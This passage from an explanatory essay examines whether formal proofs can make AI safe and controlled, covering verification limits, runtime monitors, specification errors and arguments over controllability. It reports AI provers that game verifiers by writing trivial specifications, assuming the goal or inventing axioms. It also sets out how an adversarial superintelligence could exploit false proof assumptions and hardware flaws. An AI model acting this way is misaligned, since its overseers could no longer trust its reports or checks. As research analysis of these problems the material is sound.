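In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that there is no reason to think a correctness proof would have prevented this. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of a formal specification too.

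Smith distinguished a program's relationship to the model its designers had in mind from that model's relationship to the world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first relationship, but no such theory exists for the second. A correctness proof concerns only the first, since it shows that a program and a specification, both written in terms of the same model, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Simulations have the same limitation. If the designers at Thule had tested their software on simulated attacks, the simulation would have left out the moon too.

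Smith also argued that every model has to leave things out, because otherwise it would be as complicated as the world. This is true, but many omissions are harmless. The model of the water tank, for example, leaves out the tank's colour, which doesn't affect whether the tank overflows. Smith's argument shows that no model is guaranteed to leave out only harmless things, but not that every model leaves out something dangerous.

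### Fetzer and his critics

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs running on machines, which are physical causes. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory, because we learn about physical causes from experience, which never gives certainty.

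Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) responded with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, in which they called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that people who verify programs don't promise absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had promised just that. Hoare had written that one can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" from its text, by deduction alone. At least one contribution to the dispute left out the condition about the environment.

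Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a very short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, such as "the program halts or it doesn't", then every real program on every real machine provably satisfies it. This does refute the claim, but only for specifications that tell us nothing about the machine.

The logician Jon Barwise (1989) gave a better answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He regarded program verification as applied mathematics, like calculating the orbit of a planet. Fetzer's objection applies equally to the orbit, yet astronomers have good reason to trust their predictions. Barwise blamed much of the dispute on the Fallacy of Identification, his term for confusing a model with the thing it describes. He considered models of computers unusually good because people built the computers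 and understand them. Models of a computer's users and surroundings are much worse, and he thought human psychology was far harder to model than the solar system.

*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4 still test their verified kernel, for example to check its speed and whether its interface is what they intended.

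The two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, signed the letter against Fetzer. But in a column quoted by egdaylight, a blogger, she wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, which is almost exactly Smith's view. Most of these writers could accept the following argument:

1. If the machine behaves like the model, it satisfies the specification.
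2. The machine behaves like the model in every respect that matters.
3. Therefore the machine satisfies the specification.

A proof establishes the first step and evidence supports the second. The conclusion can't be more certain than the evidence, so it is an empirical claim, as Fetzer said. The claim that a bridge will stay up is empirical too.

### Mars, cells and brains

Andrew Dickson made a more practical argument in 2024 against Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and guaranteed safe AI. He accepted that formal verification is useful for software, but doubted that anyone would soon have good enough models of the physical world to rule out the worst AI threats.

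One of Dickson's examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to search the whole state space of part of its landing system for design errors. The search did not cover the Martian wind or whether a transistor would fail during the descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cited an analysis that attributed about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

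He then considered what it would take to model a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

Even a perfect simulation needs the starting state of everything it simulates. In 2024 scientists at Google and elsewhere published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. It contained 57,000 cells and took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 zettabytes, enough to fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks. Because learning changes the brain, the map would be out of date as soon as the person learned something.

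Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesiser might contain a hidden circuit added at the factory, yet come with a valid proof about a synthesiser without one. Telling what is running at the other end of an internet connection is even harder. Omohundro recommends tamper sensors and signed records of each part's history, and both would help. But someone has to inspect the part to make the first entry in its record, and the proof then relies on their having done so honestly and well.

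The simulation examples are less convincing than they look, because a proof often doesn't need a simulation. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x, velocity v and acceleration a, and the spring has stiffness k, then ma = −kx. The energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

and it changes at a rate of v(ma + kx), which is zero. The energy therefore never changes, and the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from the centre. This covers all future times without calculating where the weight will be at any of them, much as induction covered every history of the tank.

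A proof about a virus would need a similar shortcut, and nobody knows of one. A spring has one number that stays constant and limits everything else, but biologists haven't found anything comparable in the human body.

### Can we start from physics?

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagreed, citing the physicist Sean Carroll. According to Carroll, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything that happens in everyday life. They fail only in extreme conditions, such as near black holes or at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

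This led to a long argument about whether anyone can reason from these theories up to things of practical size. One sceptic pointed out that calculations with the Standard Model are far too slow to predict how water swirls or metal bends, so we might not notice if an everyday material violated the theory. In practice, physicists use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and choose them partly by looking at experiments. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen water freeze, would not know that it forms an exotic kind of ice under high pressure.

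A former molecular dynamics researcher replied that physicists know quite well why each approximation works and what it leaves out. He expected that the Standard Model would give the right freezing point for water if computing power were unlimited. Simulations that start from basic principles already predict many properties of materials. For decades the standard method underestimated one important property of semiconductors, and researchers openly said so instead of adjusting the method to fit the data.

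Some philosophers doubt even the principle that large things depend on small ones. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) argues that we believe this mainly because we have seen cases like cloth made of threads, and that the intuition may not extend to scales far smaller than atoms.

Who is right about the principle makes little difference to verification. The researcher who defended the calculation of water's freezing point said that he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. A proof about a real device has to use a model that people can calculate with, so it needs an extra assumption at every step up from fundamental physics. The difficulty of the proof also depends on the model's level of detail. After a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024, Omohundro asked whether better engineering could guarantee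 against such failures. A critic replied that proving a ship won't lose power is trivial on a circuit diagram, because the power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. A proof at the level of particles is hopeless, and no level in between is obviously right.

### What would make DNA safe?

DNA synthesis shows how much depends on exactly which property is to be proved. The Center for AI Safety has described how terrorists might use AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety, and AI to refuse any design not "provably safe for humans".

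Taken literally, this would require a model of everything a sequence might do: whether it could become part of a virus, how that virus would spread, and how it would affect people of different ages and with different illnesses. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) says this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and points out that biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. AI has since become far better at finding proofs, but the obstacle here is missing knowledge of biology.

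The same difficulty exists in software, even though the surroundings are digital. Another critic of Omohundro asked how to prove that a program doesn't trigger an unknown bug in an old database somewhere on the internet. Each of the program's requests might be ordinary, and only a certain sequence would do damage. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of every system the program might contact, including its bugs.

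Defenders of the proposal replied that its critics had attacked an exaggerated version. The practical suggestion was a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Omohundro was shocked that people could buy synthesisers with no controls when the complete smallpox sequence is public. His version would make a sequence only if a regulator had signed it as safe, and tamper-proof hardware would enforce the rule.

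This is a much easier property to prove. The software checks the signature before it starts making a sequence, so it never starts on an unsigned one. The argument has the same form as the one for the filter that blocks a forbidden output, and it doesn't rely on any biology. It assumes that nobody can forge a signature or bypass the hardware, and that the machine makes what its software specifies.

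Someone still has to judge which sequences are dangerous, and that job now falls to the regulator. If an AI submits a new sequence that looks useful, and the regulator's experts fail to see that it is dangerous, the machine will make it even though every theorem is true. A regulator that signed only well-understood sequences would be much safer, though it would slow down research.

Tegmark and Omohundro did make the broad claim that critics attack, since they wrote "provably safe for humans". The narrow version seems well worth having. It would stop someone from ordering smallpox. A working law could also do that, but a proof could make the controls much harder to evade. It wouldn't show that a superintelligence can't design a pathogen, or that every machine has the controls.

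### Leaving room for error

When engineers don't know exactly how the world will behave, they can often prove that a system is safe for every behaviour within some limit. The tank with an inaccurate sensor was a simple case. If readings may be up to 2 litres too low, the old rule can let the tank reach 102 litres, and a threshold of 93 litres restores the proof. But the 2-litre limit is an assumption, and the error can exceed it as the sensor ages.

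Allowing for larger errors makes the assumption more likely to hold but the system less useful. If the sensor could be 20 litres out, the controller would have to stop at 75. If the model for a self-driving car allows other drivers to do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, and no way of driving is provably safe. Engineers therefore have to assume that other drivers brake and steer within certain limits, or assign probabilities to what they do.

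Proofs about moving machines often use *hybrid systems*, which are models that combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous physical motion. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes the typical result as

A → [α\*]S

Here α is one round of the system, in which the controller makes a decision and the physical system then evolves for some time. The formula means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, S holds after any number of rounds.

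Researchers have used this method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out the situations in which its advice is provably safe, and compared them with the advice the system actually gave. They found some conflicts and studied them further in simulations. The US aviation authority has since deployed ACAS X. The proof covers only part of the problem. It reasonably assumes that the aircraft have no mechanical faults and that the pilots, who are trained and want to survive, follow the advice.

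### Watching for broken assumptions

Engineers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a tool that derives a monitor from a verified model. The monitor checks whether the real system behaves as the model allows. It also checks the controller's decisions, so the controller itself doesn't need to be verified. ModelPlex proves that the monitor is correct, because a bug in the monitor could hide a broken assumption.

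We can derive a simple monitor for the tank. Each reading is within 2 litres of the truth, and an open valve adds at most 5 litres per step. From one step to the next, the reading can therefore rise by at most 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 litres if the valve was open, and by at most 4 litres if it was shut. If the reading rises by more than the limit, at least one assumption must be false, so the monitor can shut off the water main and call someone.

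But some failures look exactly like normal operation. If the sensor sticks at 90, the controller keeps adding water and the reading never changes. This is consistent with the model, because people might be drawing water as fast as it comes in, so the monitor raises no alarm even as the water overflows.

A second sensor fixes this particular problem. If the controller uses the higher of the two readings, the proof holds as long as at least one sensor is accurate to within 2 litres. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and they fail independently, both are faulty in one case in 10,000. A heatwave that damages both at once would break the new assumption that at least one is accurate.

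Monitors work well for tanks and aircraft because their models have explicit assumptions. Current AI mostly learns its world models from data. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that such a model usually doesn't contain its assumptions, limits or margins of error. It may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing what will happen if the car's camera gets worse. This makes it hard to derive a monitor from the model, because it is unclear which observations would contradict the model.

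### A limit on confidence

These points lead to a simple limit on how much any safety proof can promise. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if all its assumptions are true. Harm can occur with the assumptions true or with at least one of them false, so

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(at least one assumption is false)

If ε is one in a billion and there is a 1 per cent chance that an assumption is false, the proof supports a bound of about 1 per cent. A better proof that reduces ε to one in a trillion lowers that bound by less than one part in ten million, while halving the chance of a false assumption almost halves it.

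The chances of each assumption being false also add up. If a proof has 50 assumptions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, it can show only that the chance of its conclusion being false is at most about 5 per cent.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about catastrophic risks in general. When experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, they are giving the probability if their argument is sound. The argument may fail because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation. If such a mistake is much more likely than the calculated probability of disaster, we learn little from the calculation. A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates mistakes in the calculation, but it does not remove mistakes in the theory or the model.

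Ord and colleagues tested this on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one can be that sure of an argument in physics. However, physicists also had separate evidence, of a kind that doesn't exist for superintelligence. Cosmic rays have been causing similarly energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

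It takes a lot of evidence to make the second term small. If a manufacturer tests 1,000 level sensors and finds all of them accurate to within 2 litres, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are faulty. The manufacturer would have to test about three billion sensors, and find no faults, to support a figure of one in a billion with the same confidence.

The formula gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, though, because a false assumption often does no harm. For example, the sensor might be faulty in a tank that is never more than half full. If only one false assumption in 100 leads to an accident, a 1 per cent chance of a false assumption adds a risk of about one in 10,000. This is partly why ordinary engineering works as well as it does.

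### When something is looking for the gap

A superintelligence that wanted to get around a proof would make both of these numbers worse. It would look for a false assumption to exploit, so the chance that a false assumption leads to harm could be close to 100 per cent instead of 1 per cent. It could also make true assumptions false, and damage both sensors in the same way so that having two no longer helps.

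An AI that wants to cause harm would also need to succeed only once. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 sensors are faulty and the AI controls 1,000 tanks. There is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one tank has a faulty sensor. Perhaps none of the tanks would overflow by chance, but an AI that wants an overflow can find the faulty sensor and keep filling that tank.

For the same reason, a good safety record is less reassuring than it seems. Omohundro defended formal models by pointing out that engineers' rules keep nearly all of the world's roughly five million bridges standing. A critic answered that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever they left out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and sees this as a reason to develop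 stricter proofs.

An AI would find it very hard to break a proof's assumptions by leaving the range in which known physics works, since the accelerator that reaches the necessary energies has a ring 27 kilometres long. It would find it much easier to exploit a simplification in engineers' models of the hardware. Row-hammer and Spectre both exploited such simplifications, and neither required new physics. To prevent row-hammer, Omohundro suggests modelling the electrical behaviour of the memory, then having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never access memory in the dangerous patterns. The proof would still rest on assumptions, but they would be closer to physics and harder to break.

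Sometimes it is better to change the machine than the model. The tank's owner could fit a wide overflow pipe just below the top, leading to a drain. The tank then can't overflow, whatever the sensor, the valve or the AI does, as long as the pipe is clear and drains water faster than it can come in. Anyone can check that by looking. It is hard to think of a similar physical safeguard against a new pathogen or a persuasive lie.

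## Can "safe" be written down as a specification?

Anyone who wants to rule out persuasive lies must first define them. A proof covers only the property in its specification, so even a perfect model and a bug-free checker don't protect against a mistake in the specification. Suppose the owner of a 100-litre tank types an extra zero, and the specification requires v(n) ≤ 1,000 instead of v(n) ≤ 100. A controller that keeps filling until the volume reaches 995 litres can be correctly proved to meet the specification, but the tank will overflow.

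A specification doesn't have to match people's intentions exactly. If S is the property they want and S′ is the one they wrote down, the proof protects them as long as

S′ ⇒ S

which means that every behaviour S′ allows is acceptable. A limit of 90 litres would be safe, though it would waste some of the tank. If the specification is too strict, people lose usefulness. If it is too loose, they lose safety, and nothing in the proof warns them.

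### Properties that are hard to state

Some properties take one line to specify, and others have resisted definition for centuries.

| Property | What the specification has to define |
|---|---|
| The program never reads past the end of a list | Lists and memory addresses |
| Two motors never run in opposite directions at once | Two of the program's outputs |
| No payment exceeds £100 | One of the program's outputs |
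| The AI deceives nobody | What the AI takes to be true, what its listeners will come to believe, and which false impressions count |
| The AI does no harm | What counts as harm, to whom, over how long, and compared with what alternative |
| The AI respects people's wishes | Whose wishes, at what time, and what to do when they conflict |

Even for ordinary software, engineers have to choose which properties to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Engineers might care about memory errors, the order in which items come out, or whether one part can block another. But once they have chosen a property, they can write it down exactly.

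Deception is harder to specify because it depends on more than the sentence itself. A rule against false statements would allow the true sentence "The sensor passed its last inspection", which could still mislead the tank's owner if that inspection was ten years ago.

The obvious definitions of harm also fail. "Nobody dies" is impossible to satisfy, since about 60 million people die every year whatever an AI does. "The AI causes no deaths" requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If an AI diverts an ambulance to save two patients and a third dies waiting, whether the AI caused that death depends on which alternative its action is compared with.

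A definition of "safe" can be made exact by making it crude. For example, "At least seven billion people are alive on 1 January 2100" is nearly precise enough to formalise, but an AI could satisfy it while imprisoning all of them.

### The unknown fault

In the debate over Dickson's critique, a supporter of proof-carrying code asked how to rule out an unknown fault in an old database. He had no doubt that people could prove a program safe from attack, but proving that it is no threat to anything else seemed to him a different kind of problem.

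The simplest specification forbids the program to contact other computers. That is easy to state and prove, but such a program can't book a flight. A second attempt might require the program to follow the database's published rules. This fails because the fault is precisely a case in which the database goes wrong although every request follows the rules. What people actually want is something like this:

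No sequence of requests that the program might send will damage any system, whatever state the system starts in.

The main obstacle is that "every system" includes servers whose code the people writing the proof have never seen. They could assume that all those servers work correctly, but then they would be assuming that the fault cannot occur. The length of the sequences matters less, since induction can cover sequences of any length.

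"Damage" is just as hard to specify, because it has to include indirect consequences. A corrupted entry in a parts catalogue might make another company's program order the wrong valve, and a year later the valve might fail in a hospital. The specification has to cover every such chain and determine whether each result counts as damage. That depends on context, since deleting a record is routine in some databases and disastrous in others.

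Computers are the easy case because someone could in principle copy the old database exactly, faults included, but nobody can do that with a person or, as in the dispute over DNA synthesis, with a human body.

Omohundro's main aim is to protect the other systems instead. The owner of a database knows what it is for, and so can specify that no sequence of requests corrupts it. This divides one unmanageable specification into many that people could write. But it protects only the systems whose owners have written such specifications, so neglected old servers would probably remain unprotected.

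### When AI writes the specification

AI now writes many formal statements, so researchers have begun to measure how often these mean what they should. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions, used an AI to introduce an error into each, and asked eight AI systems to translate both versions into Lean. If Lean accepts a proof of a translated false step, the translator has silently corrected the error.

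The false claim that 3^x = 5 implies 3^(x+2) = 51 comes from this work. Given the true version, with 45 instead of 51, the same translator correctly made x a real number rather than a natural number.

All four specialised translators often corrected errors in this way, and the ones that handled true steps best did it most. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training them to produce provable statements. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less.

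Specifications of programs go wrong in similar ways. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked AI models to write specifications for 581 programming problems in Verus. Each specification has a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the acceptable outputs. They illustrate the possible mistakes with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent:

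- The precondition excludes lists with repeated numbers, so the proof guarantees nothing about them.
- The precondition allows unsorted lists, so a correct program may fail verification.
- The postcondition doesn't allow −1, so a correct program fails again.
- The postcondition accepts any position where the number occurs, so an incorrect program passes.

Only the first and last of these mistakes weaken the guarantee. The other two make the proof fail, which at least gives someone a reason to look for the mistake.

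The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. The tests included inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's programs. When Agarwal and colleagues used an AI to judge the specifications instead, it missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files in which AI had written both the specification and the proof. Only 42.3 per cent of the files that Verus accepted got through three further checks unflagged. One accepted specification, for a program that should return a shortest list from a collection, required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the program could therefore return [9]. The 42.3 per cent figure probably understates the share of good specifications, because some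 flags mean only that Verus could not prove a specification equivalent to the reference version.

The newest models do much better, at least in mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus's figures of 89.5 and 60.5 per cent came from an early version of *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026). In the current version, Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of an agent's translations of 227 textbook statements as well-formed, and 57.7 per cent also satisfied two AI judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected were wrong. But when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements, an AI judge accepted 83 per cent of each model's translations. A closer review, also by AI, found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 well-formed translations that the judge had rejected.

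Mistranslation may therefore become a minor problem for statements that are already precise, but textbook theorems are about as precise as English gets, and "do no harm" is much vaguer.

### When finished proofs earn a reward

Suppose an AI can prove the intended statement in 20 per cent of cases and a weaker one in 95 per cent. If its training rewards every finished proof equally, attempting the weaker statement brings almost five times as much reward on average. Training will therefore steer the AI towards the weaker statement, even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

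In the extreme cases, any program meets a specification because no input satisfies its precondition or every output satisfies its postcondition. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that under a simple reward, an empty specification that passes can score higher than a meaningful one whose proof fails. In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on a verifier's results began to write weak specifications that passed trivially, so the researchers added a reward for stronger ones.

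An AI can also leave the specification unchanged and assume the conclusion. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a program that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The AI put the property it had to prove into an "assume" command, which Verus takes as true without checking, so Verus accepted the proof.

Feedback from a checker can have a similar effect without any training. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model Lean's error messages and had it try again, the number of well-formed translations rose from 54 to 203, out of 227. The number of these that the judges considered faithful rose from 45 to 127, but the number they considered unfaithful rose from 9 to 76.

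These tendencies are not inevitable. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, 2026) gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the statement and proof together. They tended to report failure, even when the instructions encouraged them to force a proof. When Kim split the task into two stages, however, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms while proving, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated the premises. Comparing the stages exposed the invented axioms but not the mistranslations, because DeepSeek-R1's output was consistent across both.

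If people supply the specification, the remedy is fairly simple. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses an audit that rejects any answer that changes the specification or assumes what it should prove, even if the answer passes the verifier. Models trained this way still became much better at producing verified code. But if the AI writes the specification, the audit has no original to compare it with.

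### Whose values?

Großmann argues that human values don't give an AI a single, stable target, and he separates three difficulties. People have to decide what the target should be, although they disagree. They then have to find out what people actually want and what an action's consequences will be. The target also changes over time.

People disagree even over small technical tasks. When researchers tried to remove stereotypes from a language system, they broke its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had no formula for deciding which associations were unfair. Großmann also cites work suggesting that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement for combining people's preferences.

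Changes in people's preferences over time are a particular problem for verification because an AI may cause them. Suppose the specification requires that 90 per cent of people approve of the results after a year. An AI could satisfy it by doing what people want or by persuading them to want what it did, and a proof that it met the specification would not show which it had done. Using only the preferences people have today would prevent this, but it would also preserve today's mistakes. Norms that most people accepted a few decades ago now seem wrong to many.

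One reply is that an AI should follow principles that come from a fair process, so that people needn't agree on values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but notes that someone still has to define a fair process.

Großmann's argument is strong against a specification of everything people value, but weaker against a specification of safety, which only has to exclude outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, such as an AI killing people. He answers that this assumes we can identify the catastrophic risks in advance, and that small changes in a complex society can grow in ways nobody foresees. That is a good reason to doubt any list of dangerous actions, but he concedes that an AI can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

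### Forbidding particular things

The most practical reply is to forbid particular things and leave "safe" undefined. Defenders of provable safety suggest, for example, AI chips that work only in a certain place or stop after a set time. Such rules are short and don't require agreement about values.

They give up coverage. Großmann imagines an AI that has to build a secure chat app without attacking any software. It notices an unknown flaw in a popular encryption library and uses an unusual workaround to avoid the faulty function. Anyone who wonders why it used the workaround can now find the flaw. The AI has obeyed its rule, and adding a rule against unusual workarounds would prevent a lot of good engineering. An AI that wants to do harm can also search for whatever the list leaves out, as it would search for a false assumption.

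### Avoiding side effects

A more general rule would require an AI to change as little as possible beyond its task. Großmann mentions a proposal by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that an AI should preserve the ability to carry out other tasks in future. An AI watering a garden, for example, shouldn't empty the tank, because someone may need water later. The specification doesn't have to list the harms, since many would stop people from doing things they could do before.

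But useful actions also close off possibilities. A new bridge takes up land and steel, and a successful new medicine may bankrupt the maker of an old one. A strict limit on side effects would forbid both, while a loose one would allow some harms. The specification also has to define which future tasks matter, and people will disagree about that partly because they disagree about values. Großmann accepts that the method can work in controlled settings but thinks it is much harder to apply in an open society. The method also doesn't solve the problem of the old database, because a verifier can't count a side effect that its model leaves out.

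### Letting people read it

People could also keep specifications short enough to read and approve personally. This would catch an extra zero, and probably an empty postcondition, but it is less reliable for subtle mistakes. One statement in Zhang and colleagues' study was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The Lean version looks right, but when a matrix has no inverse, Lean's mathematical library defines its inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

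Statements that experts have published as correct answers also contain errors. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit of 367 formal statements from a standard mathematical benchmark, found that 104 were false and another 100 differed from the original in some other way. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 reference specifications for closer review and found probable defects in 36.

Software can help reviewers by testing a specification on examples with known answers or checking whether it is empty. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes an automatic check for changes in meaning that needs no reference version and did substantially better than an AI judge. These tools make review more reliable, but people can carefully review only a limited amount. A specification short enough for them to review has to leave things out or use words like "harm" whose definitions fill hundreds of pages elsewhere.

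### Putting the uncertainty into the specification

The specification could instead include several definitions of harm. Guaranteed safe AI allows this, since its specifications assign a number to each policy, not just a yes or no. Suppose people can't agree whether harm means deaths, deaths and serious injuries, or any lasting loss of freedom, so they give these definitions weights of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. A verifier finds that a plan's risk of harm is 0.1 per cent under the first, 0.2 per cent under the second and 30 per cent under the third. The weighted average is about 3 per cent.

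If the 5 per cent limit applies to the average risk across definitions, the plan passes, even though people who care most about freedom face a 30 per cent risk of what they regard as a disaster. If the risk has to stay below 5 per cent under every definition, the plan fails. The second rule is safer, but with enough definitions it would reject almost every plan. Neither rule helps if all the definitions omit the harm that actually occurs.

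An AI could learn the weights from people's behaviour, so nobody would have to set them in advance. Großmann objects that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people value. A smoker who buys cigarettes may want to quit. The AI could also stop and ask people whenever the definitions lead to different verdicts. This would make it slower, and would protect people only if the AI couldn't influence their answers.

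## If a superintelligence cannot be verified, can it still be controlled?

Nobody has fully defined harm, so nobody can yet prove that a superintelligence would never cause any. Yampolskiy concludes from limits like this one that people could not control such a system. Tegmark and Omohundro think that people could, but only by proving it safe. Both conclusions depend on the premise that control requires a proof.

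### Two arguments from the same premise

In a 2020 paper on controllability, Yampolskiy collected evidence from many fields that people can't fully control advanced AI. The part about verification comes down to this:

1. People can control a superintelligence only if they can verify that it is safe.
2. Nobody can verify that a superintelligence is safe.
3. Therefore people cannot control a superintelligence.

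The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Yampolskiy supports the second premise partly by arguing that every verifier needs another verifier to check it, which leads to a regress.

Tegmark and Omohundro keep the first premise and deny the second. They describe proof as the only path that guarantees a safe, controlled AI, and in 2023 they expected it to become technically feasible soon. Their version is:

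1. People can control a superintelligence only if they can verify that it is safe.
2. With help from AI, people will soon be able to verify this.
3. Therefore people can control a superintelligence.

This conclusion doesn't follow yet, because the first premise makes verification necessary for control but not sufficient. Tegmark and Omohundro also have to show that a verified superintelligence would stay under control, which is why so much of their proposal concerns hardware and the rules for changing the rules.

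Even a separate proof for every AI system might not be enough to prevent harm. Großmann argues that AI systems that are each aligned with people's values can still cause harm together. Suppose two pumps draw from a water main that supplies 100 litres a minute, and each comes with a proof that it never takes more than 60. Both proofs can be valid while the main runs short. An engineer could prove a limit for the two pumps together, but a similar proof for a superintelligence would require a list of all the systems and institutions it would interact with, and nobody has one.

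### What a missing proof shows

Whether Yampolskiy's second premise is true depends on what "safe" means. People can already prove that an AI behind a filter never emits a certain forbidden output, however intelligent it is. They cannot currently prove that an AI never harms anyone, because they have neither a specification of that property nor a good enough world model. The premise is therefore false for some narrow properties and currently true for the broad one, although no theorem shows that it will stay true.

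Failing to prove that an AI is safe does not prove that it is dangerous. When a sound verifier rejects an AI, this shows only that the verifier could not find a proof of safety. The rejection is more worrying if the verifier rarely rejects safe systems.

Failure to verify an AI is stronger evidence of danger when the verifier can certify most safe AIs. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidate AIs are safe, and that a sound verifier certifies 20 per cent of the safe ones. It certifies 100 and rejects 900, of which 400 are safe. A rejected AI therefore has a 44 per cent chance of being safe, only slightly below the original 50 per cent. If the verifier could certify 95 per cent of the safe ones, it would reject 525, of which only 25, or about 5 per cent, would be safe. Today's verifiers can prove so little about large neural networks that failing to certify one is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

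None of this makes it sensible to switch on a system with a 56 per cent chance of being dangerous. Yampolskiy thinks researchers should first show that the control problem can be solved, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build a superintelligence. That is reasonable for a technology that might kill everyone, and people can accept it without believing that control is impossible.

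### What counts as control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Each successive kind takes more account of the passenger's needs but leaves the passenger less to decide. Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

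These kinds of control differ in who makes the decisions. The first premise also depends on how sure people must be that the arrangement will last.

If control means certainty, a superintelligence that cannot be verified cannot be controlled, almost by definition, since only a proof could provide certainty, and even a proof depends on its assumptions. But by that standard, nobody controls an ordinary car, because its brakes might fail. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path that *guarantees* control has the same weakness, because other methods might provide enough control without a guarantee.

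Control might instead mean keeping the risk of disaster below a level that people accept. A proof is one way to do this, and whether it is the only way depends on how low that level is and how good the other evidence is.

A third possibility is that control means the ability to notice and correct mistakes. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, favours something like this for AI security. It has published a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presents it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Yampolskiy uses similar limits to argue that control is impossible, so the theorems alone don't determine how people should respond.

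People would need the power to correct even a verified AI, because some dangers depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work looks harmless, but a new pathogen might later emerge that relies on almost the same interaction, and the AI's skill would be useful to an attacker. A specification written before the pathogen appeared could hardly have covered it.

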